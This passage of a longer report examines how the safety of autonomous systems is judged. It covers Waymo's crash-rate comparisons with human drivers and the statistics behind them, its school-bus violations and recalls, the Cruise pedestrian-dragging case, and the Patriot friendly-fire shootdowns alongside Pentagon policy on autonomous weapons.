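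The human figures come from state records of crashes and distances driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Crash rates also vary within a county, so Waymo weights each small area in proportion to the miles its taxis drive there.

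Only the any-injury benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes. It assumes that 32 per cent of crashes are missing from police figures, which raises the benchmark by nearly half. That share is the least certain number in the comparison, because it is a national estimate and reporting habits may differ between cities. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. The other two benchmarks probably make human drivers look somewhat safer than they are, because they are not corrected.

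A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or the vehicles in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A taxi company counts its own vehicles, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

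Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day because it has only annual figures for human mileage. Its current cities also get little snow, so its record does not support claims about driving in Minneapolis winters.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used these methods in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. They sorted crashes into eleven types. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 per cent lower than the human benchmark, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 87 to 99. Its rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower, and no crash type had a significantly higher rate.

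Waymo's newer figures are weakest for rear-end collisions. Its cars had 88 with injuries, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 that human drivers would have had. These 88 crashes make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The company does not publish who was at fault, so the figures do not show how often another driver ran into a taxi that was behaving properly.

### Objections to the comparison

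Waymo has an interest in the result. The company describes the 56.7-million-mile study as its own paper, and it also supplies the mileage. It points out that journals reviewed the methods, that the law requires operators to report the crashes to NHTSA, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Outsiders still have to trust the mileage, but the advantage in serious injuries would disappear only if the cars had driven about a twentieth of the distance Waymo reports.

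Other sources suggest the same. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data. It uses reports from every company that files them with NHTSA. Intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, as one would expect if those types had fallen most. The method cannot show whether crashes fell overall.

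The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Claims for property damage were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers, and claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower. Insurance claims provide data separate from police reports, but the study is not fully independent because Waymo took part in it.

A more serious objection concerns the choice of benchmark. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats comparisons per mile as stronger evidence than bare incident counts, but says their strength depends on how closely the miles compared match in geography, driving conditions and operating domain. The average driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many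 miles sober and attentive people drive. The insurance study did set a higher standard by comparing Waymo with human drivers in recent car models, and the reductions shrank only slightly, to 86 and 90 per cent.

Professional drivers are another natural comparison. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers when Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there. Rates across the human, supervised and driverless groups ranged from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, and were higher for Waymo's rival Cruise than for Waymo. The mileage was too low to show much about injuries. The gap between the two companies suggests that Waymo's record is evidence about Waymo rather than driverless cars in general.

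Waymo also chose which outcomes to display. Waymo (2025) announced in its June 2025 release notes that its website would focus on the most severe outcomes because they measure safety more directly. The results for minor crashes had been less favourable. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (2024), an earlier study at 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues compared all crashes with damage or injury against six benchmarks and found a significant reduction in only three. They urged caution because so many minor human crashes go unreported, which seems a fair reason for setting those comparisons aside. The figures can still be downloaded.

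Waymo excludes from the comparison crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed, because police data also omit cars that nobody hit. This makes the two sets of data match, but the count may miss a collision that a taxi causes behind it by braking abruptly. Crash rates also cannot capture dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as the failures to stop for school buses that led Waymo to recall its software.

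Empty seats probably explain little of the fall in injury crashes, even though an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. Waymo says that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash and that airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes.

The hardest objection is that Waymo adds together miles from every software version it has run without a driver, although passengers ride only with the current one. Waymo argues that recent miles dominate the total, that splitting the data by version would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool data on automatic brakes from different manufacturers. The first point is correct, since the cars drove almost four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles after January 2025. But an average over past versions cannot rule out that the latest update made something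 worse. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a faulty repair can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that only a long run without failures can show that a repair has not harmed it.

For serious injuries, Waymo could avoid the problem by starting a new count with each version. The benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, so 3/r is about 14 million miles without a serious injury. In early 2026 the fleet was driving that far roughly every four weeks. No version is likely to stay in service long enough for the same approach to work for deaths.

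### Simulation

Developers can make up some of the shortfall with a simulator, which can repeat a rare event thousands of times without endangering anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat fatal human mistakes, but it can reveal little about mistakes that only a machine would make, because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had.

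Evidence from simulation is also only as reliable as the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their earlier paper and accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, but said that confidence was now limited by how trustworthy the test equipment was, including the part that decides whether the program gave the right answer. An assessor who sees a 5 per cent chance that simulated pedestrians behave unrealistically cannot remove that doubt by running another billion simulated miles.

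Regulators increasingly depend on evidence from simulation. UN Regulation 185, a new international rule for automated driving, requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that the test environments are credible. Until recently, manufacturers had no internationally agreed way to show this. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (2026) reported on 5 November that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had issued a standard for doing so, ISO/PAS 34506. It covers how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work. Manufacturers can use the standard to support an application for approval under the UN rule, but they must still meet the rule's own requirements.

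Simulated miles can be converted into a failure rate only if the simulator is credible and its scenarios include the hazards of real roads about as often as they occur. Designers can copy known hazards, but nobody can be sure of including the unknown ones, so simulation does not remove the problem of open environments.

### Starting from prior evidence

The 3/r formula leaves out everything an assessor knows before the test begins. Bayesian methods include it by starting with a probability that the car is safe enough, based on its design and earlier tests, and updating that probability as miles accumulate. But a standard Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has beliefs that detailed. The assessor has to make up the missing details, and these can determine the answer when the data contain few or no failures.

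Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a more cautious version, called conservative Bayesian inference, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90 per cent sure that the cars meet an engineering goal. The method then uses whichever detailed opinion consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

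In the main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, but the road test only has to show that it is at least as safe. A 90 per cent belief that the car meets the goal means odds of 9 to 1, and the required 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double the odds. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent of belief falls on cars barely more dangerous than human drivers, because these are the unsafe cars most likely to pass. Such a car has a chance of about e^(−pn) of killing nobody over n miles, where p is the human death rate per mile, while a car that meets the goal almost always kills nobody. A test without deaths therefore multiplies the odds by nearly e^(pn), and the odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

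An assessor who starts out 10 per cent sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 476 million miles without a death. One who starts out 50 per cent sure needs about 273 million, almost exactly what the classical formula gives. If nobody had died in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the record would be enough for an assessor who started out slightly more than 50 per cent sure.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a strong prior belief on simulation, on run-time monitors (such as one that brings the car to a safe stop), and on how often similar systems turned out to be as safe as their developers expected. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how many earlier systems that last check would need. Someone with no prior opinion who has seen n successes in n attempts can expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90 per cent, a developer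 would need eight earlier systems that had all met the goal. No company has eight earlier driverless cars proven to be 100 times safer than human drivers.

The conservative method requires far more driving once there have been deaths. After 43 deaths, showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles with classical statistics and 79 billion with the conservative method, even if the assessor was 90 per cent sure at the start.

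Zhao and colleagues also worked out how much an old version's miles should count for a new one. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if the assessor is 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million.

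Surprisingly, the last figure is more than the old version originally needed. This is because the assessor had strong grounds for trusting the old version's design, but has only a fairly weak belief that the change did no harm. The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city. On this account, Waymo may count its older miles to the extent that it can show its updates are harmless, so tests of each update matter more than the total mileage.

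### How safe is safe enough

Counting miles cannot establish how safe a car ought to be. Waymo approves each release through a safety case and uses its crash record only afterwards, to check that process. It also cites a RAND model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is sound if the cars really are slightly safer. But Kalra and Paddock showed that a slight advantage is the hardest kind to confirm by road testing, so a policy of early release would often assume an advantage that had not been proved.

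Britain has set a stricter threshold in law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that 41 per cent of fatal crashes in the United States involve alcohol, so leaving out drunk drivers alone could lower the benchmark crash rate considerably.

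Nobody can measure the crash rate of careful and competent drivers directly, because no agency records how far they drive. Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes is about 5 per cent of the average human rate, and probably no more than 15 per cent. If careful and competent drivers have half as many serious crashes per mile as average drivers, Waymo would comfortably meet their standard on American streets, but if they have a tenth as many, its record would not yet show whether it does. For deaths, halving the benchmark rate would double the distance that must be driven without a death, to 550 million miles.

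The draft Statement that the government put out for consultation in 2026 covers obeying traffic rules, controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, behaving predictably, staying within defined limits and protecting vulnerable road users, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, supports the draft but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. The weak point of the British test is its lack of an agreed measure. Courts can judge whether one person drove carefully on one occasion, but a regulator has to judge software that will drive millions of miles. Without an agreed measure, two regulators could reach different verdicts on software that had three serious crashes over a distance in which an average driver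 would have had 58.

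## School buses and a dragged pedestrian: what crash rates leave out

Waymo's low crash rate is weak evidence that its cars obey any particular traffic rule. From September 2025, its taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Nobody has reported a collision in these incidents.

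### From Atlanta to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very probably happened before.

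Waymo traced the fault to a software update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. The update, dated 20 August, reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the path.

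Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. On 20 November, the Austin school district complained of five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district demanded that the taxis stop running from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The five violations do not show that the correction failed, because some cars had not yet received it.

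Later citations are harder to explain away. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reported that Austin had issued a 20th citation by 1 December. Four days later, Waymo announced a voluntary recall but said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but did not change how they drove, because all of them already had the new software. By mid-January 2026, School Transportation News put the Austin total at 24.

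The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, opened its own inquiry on 23 January. It later added a 25 March incident to the inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 vehicles. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency states in its filing that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but it keeps the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citation since March. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new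 or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

The majority of violations could have come after the fix even if it had halved their rate, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Waymo's reply and the agency's statement could also both be true, since the later incidents may have happened before April or may not have led to a citation.

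However, Austin had documented 19 violations by 20 November 2025, and only a handful of the violations with public dates came later. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds only six from Atlanta. NHTSA's majority therefore probably includes incidents that have not been made public.

### Why a safe fleet can keep breaking one rule

A crash rate averages over all driving, and encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of it. Waymo said its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Carrier Management, 2026), while they drove millions of miles. Illegally passing a stopped bus also seldom ends in a collision, because a child has to be in the car's path and the car has to fail to avoid them.

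If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the 25 violations in the Austin and Atlanta counts would add an average of 0.025 injury crashes to the 183 in Waymo's record up to June 2026. Even 1,000 violations would add an average of only one. Few parents would accept that risk at a bus stop, but no comparison of crash rates could detect it.

Cars that share software also share its mistakes. Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who spoke at the 2019 workshop, quotes an Austin school police officer as saying that about 98 per cent of people who received a violation notice for passing a bus in the first semester did not receive a second. Fining one Waymo car does not change how it drives until engineers change the software, but a successful change corrects every car.

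Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* also compares violations per car. Austin had recorded 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 for every 100, against roughly one for every 100 cars with human drivers. This exaggerates the difference because a taxi spends much more time on the road. NHTSA's figures for October 2025 imply that each Waymo car drove about 1,000 miles a week, roughly four times as far as a typical private car. Adjusting for distance would reduce the gap from about twelvefold to about threefold, which still contradicts any claim that the taxis were better than people at stopping for school buses.

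Waymo argued in its defence that its cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. That is a good reason to keep the taxis in Austin, but the district had asked only for a pause at school times. Koopman argues that a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each situation, and that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operating domain until it had solved the problem. The company could have avoided bus stops at their scheduled times, or treated every stopped school bus as if children were boarding.

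The district's version would have restricted Waymo for more than eight hours a day. Some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often and had received more than 7,000 violation notices for passing Austin's school buses. Koopman's narrower restriction would have avoided most of these drawbacks, and Waymo's average safety record is not a reason to reject it.

### What would show that a fix works

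The August update illustrates why an approval may no longer be valid after a software change. The feature for priority vehicles was old, and it malfunctioned only after engineers changed a different part of the program. Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the fault appeared, so it could not have shown up in those miles.

Waymo may also have fixed a real fault without fixing the whole problem. Koopman objects that the company's explanation does not match the videos, in which many of the cars did not visibly slow down or stop. Waymo attributed 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault, while Austin had 19 documented violations by 20 November. The two counts may use different criteria, but they leave room for a second cause, which would explain why violations continued after the fix.

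Evidence that a fix works should therefore come from encounters with school buses after the update. The 3/r formula works here too, with encounters in place of miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Waymo's fleet could log that many in a week or two. A limit of one failure in 100,000 would require 300,000 encounters without a failure, which might take more than a year.

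Someone would have to check every encounter, and the sample would need enough variety in streets, light patterns and directions of approach. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars near school buses in the meantime. Waymo's months without a citation are some evidence, but they include the summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it.

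According to Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, two other recalls in 2026 followed a similar course, one over flooded roads and the other over construction zones on freeways. Waymo recorded one construction-zone event on 11 April and five on 19 April, and responded by restricting where its cars could go on freeways. Seven more events followed on 18 May, and it stopped all freeway driving the next day. The company had eventually withdrawn its cars from conditions they could not handle, which it had refused to do around school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

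No US authority had to approve any of these updates before release. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after a defect appears. UN Regulation 156, which applies in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, requires manufacturers to have an approved process for managing software updates and to notify the authority when an update affects something the authority has approved. Makers of some medical software can have planned changes approved in advance. Either arrangement would force a company to consider side effects before release. But the August fault arose from an interaction that Waymo's engineers had apparently not foreseen, so they probably would not have identified it even if they had been required to list the functions each update affected.

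### The remote worker's answer

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus for a reason unrelated to the fault in the recall. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus was picking up children on a five-lane street in Austin shortly before 8 a.m., with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

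Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went by. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms, and another car followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people.

The car's software first responded correctly, then followed a remote worker's wrong advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but Waymo's car followed it. The report asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither explanation seems likely. Waymo's workers without US licences are in the Philippines, and this worker was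 in Michigan. The average delay for Waymo's American staff is 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the bus is standing still. The NTSB has yet to determine the cause.

Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at a time for some 3,000 taxis, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The workers give advice and do not drive. Waymo describes one exception in Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but the company had used this only in training.

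All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars, and no federal standard governs this work. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much Waymo's crash record depends on its staff. The record is evidence about the cars and staff together, and it may not hold if the fleet grows faster than the staff or if Waymo changes what it shows them. An argument that a driverless taxi is safe has to cover the staff who help it, including what happens when they give a wrong answer.

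### The Cruise accident

A driverless taxi seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 through a manoeuvre its designers had intended as a safety measure. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first and fled. The impact threw her in front of the taxi, which also hit her. The taxi then carried out the manoeuvre, moving forward about 20 feet with her underneath, but she survived.

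The second movement was an attempt to pull over. Engineers design driverless cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a crash or a fault, which usually means stopping out of the way of traffic. Cruise later said that the software had classified the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one. Pulling over is often safe after a side impact, but if the car has run into someone, that person may be underneath it.

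Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists several errors besides the wrong classification. The software did not recognise that the car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian, and it lost track of her afterwards. When the robotaxi began to pull over, the software no longer took into account that the vehicle had probably just run over a person. It also failed to detect her while the robotaxi dragged her, although her legs were partly visible to one of the cameras.

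Cruise called the first impact unavoidable, but Koopman concludes that the taxi had several possible ways to avoid it. A crash database would record the sequence as a serious-injury crash started by a human driver. That record cannot settle the disagreement or show how much of the harm came from the dragging.

Koopman suggests that the car could have waited for a remote worker's confirmation before moving. That would probably have helped, because the remote staff seem to have realised almost at once what was happening. In Austin, however, a remote worker's confirmation caused the violation. The safer rule in both cases is to stay still unless there is strong evidence that moving is safe, and a remote worker's confirmation is not strong evidence when the car's own cameras show a stop arm. Designers cannot apply this rule everywhere, because staying still on a fast road can also be dangerous.

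### What the regulators were told

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with the authorities. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) draws on the firm's report. The remote staff, who worked for a contractor, knew about the dragging, but the information did not reach Cruise's crisis team, which discovered the dragging itself early the next morning.

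Even so, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials from the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles that day, according to Electrek (2024). Cruise's representatives did not mention it in the meetings and relied on "letting the video speak for itself". The company had also given journalists a statement and an early video that omitted the dragging, and did not correct them.

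Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and a hostile attitude to regulators. It also found that Cruise had fundamentally misunderstood its duty to be open with the government and the public.

California suspended Cruise's permission to operate without drivers on 24 October 2023, as Luu notes in a summary of the report. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and about a quarter of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. Fortune (2024) reported that the company could be fined $1.5 million for leaving out key details and had offered to pay $75,000. In late 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General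 Motors stopped funding its taxi business.

Waymo has not faced a comparable finding, but its regulators also depend on what the company gives them. On 24 November 2025, a week after the school bus fix reached the whole fleet, the head of NHTSA's defects office was still asking whether there was a fix. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, also asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school times and whether it planned a recall.

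The formal request that followed, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), shows how much information the agency lacked. It asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. It also asked for the software version in each incident, video of the car and the remote staff, and every relevant design change since March 2020. A company that fails to answer risks penalties of up to $139 million, but NHTSA has few ways to tell if an answer is incomplete.

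Cameras on Austin's school buses, which Waymo did not control, recorded violations continuing after the company had said its fixes were sufficient. Cameras monitor few other traffic rules on this scale, and companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not every broken rule. Waymo's internal monitoring had picked up a school bus incident from 22 September, the date of the Atlanta incident, but NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the news.

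## Autonomous weapons: testing for an enemy who adapts

In Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries, which track incoming missiles by radar and shoot them down, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed the three people aboard. The machine made the mistake and people failed to correct it, whereas in the Austin school bus case a remote worker gave wrong advice to a car that had correctly stopped. The official Patriot inquiries show how human backup can fail even when the crew follows its procedures. Neither inquiry blamed enemy deception, but designers of autonomous weapons have to expect that too.

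### The Patriot shootdowns

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members instantly.

The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and it seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. When no answer came, they fired in self-defence.

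Patriot's computer recognises missiles partly by how they fly. Its programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado jet met them. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Several other safeguards also failed. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew got no cockpit warning. The battery could send an encrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped if the Tornado's equipment had no power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could see little of what other units knew about the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation,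 meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was acting alone.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made the operators at all three sites increasingly confident in the identification. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

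The agreement between the three sites was weak evidence because their errors were probably not independent. The two batteries presumably classified targets with the same software, like two aircraft channels that run the same program, and the command centre had already heard from one of the batteries.

The US and British inquiries into the Tornado shootdown differed in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty IFF equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the army used it, including the rules themselves.

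### Why the crews trusted the machine

The British board found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises had not focused on identifying false alarms. A delay in firing would have been the Tornado crew's best protection, because the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The board says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley's study for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), says they had less than ten seconds. The board and Hawley may be counting from different moments. The crew could have checked again in a minute, but their approval would have been little more than a formality if they had only ten seconds.

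The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles. US batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, which was about 0.005 per cent of sorties but 18 per cent of the eleven targets those batteries engaged. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the errors had stayed the same, the share of engagements would have been about 0.2 per cent. Even if the system's accuracy never changed, trusting it could therefore be sensible in a war with many enemy missiles and reckless in one with few.

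Hawley traces the crews' trust to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated most of the work and left the operators to handle whatever the software could not. Nobody had paid much attention to what those remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. The army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

A series of operational tests had shown the army that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but developers did not fully correct the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. The army assumed that operators would compensate and never tested the assumption. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had revealed problems in telling friend from foe.

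More testing alone would therefore not have prevented the accidents. By the 3/r formula, the army would have needed 60,000 sorties without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that Patriot would mistakenly attack fewer than one in 20,000. That is more sorties than the coalition flew in the war. But the army did not need a precise failure rate to tighten the criteria or warn its crews.

A person can correct a machine only with some information the machine lacks, time to use it and a reason to doubt the result. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of any of these. Its main check was the IFF challenge, but the computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying the aircraft as a missile. Waiting also seemed dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the crew's own battery. Nothing on the display warned the crew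 that the classification might be wrong, whereas the FAA lets aircraft makers count on pilots to respond to a failure only when a recognisable warning alerts them to it.

Both the Defense Science Board and Hawley's team recommended giving operators more control. The army tested new software and a new command post in 2006, but Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too frequent. The test unit's training had fallen short in the ways his team had warned about. Hawley also objects that the army treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of the system's performance. A requirement for human control needs its own evidence, from trials in which the machine is sometimes wrong and testers record how often people notice.

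### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first published in 2012 and revised in 2023. Its stated purpose is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to support reviews, but no major new limits on development.

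The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular column of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. The definition does not depend on whether the weapon uses AI, so a simple rule-based program can make a weapon autonomous.

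Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The table shows how the rules would apply to some typical weapons.

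| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank an operator has picked | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank of a given model | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| A supervised battery that shoots down missiles or drones attacking an occupied base | No, because it defends people against urgent or massed attacks |
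| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from incoming drones | No, because it defends an uncrewed vessel against objects |
| A jammer that disables drones without an operator's command | No, if it uses only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects |

The exemption for defending bases would cover a battery like Patriot if it fired automatically at missiles under supervision. The exemption is understandable, since such a weapon may have only seconds to react and is meant to hit objects. But it can still kill people, as Patriot did when it shot down the Tornado with two crew aboard. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, but not the senior review by three officials from outside the programme. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for other weapons in urgent cases.

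The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that this phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones, and called for transparent reviews, few waivers and an international treaty.

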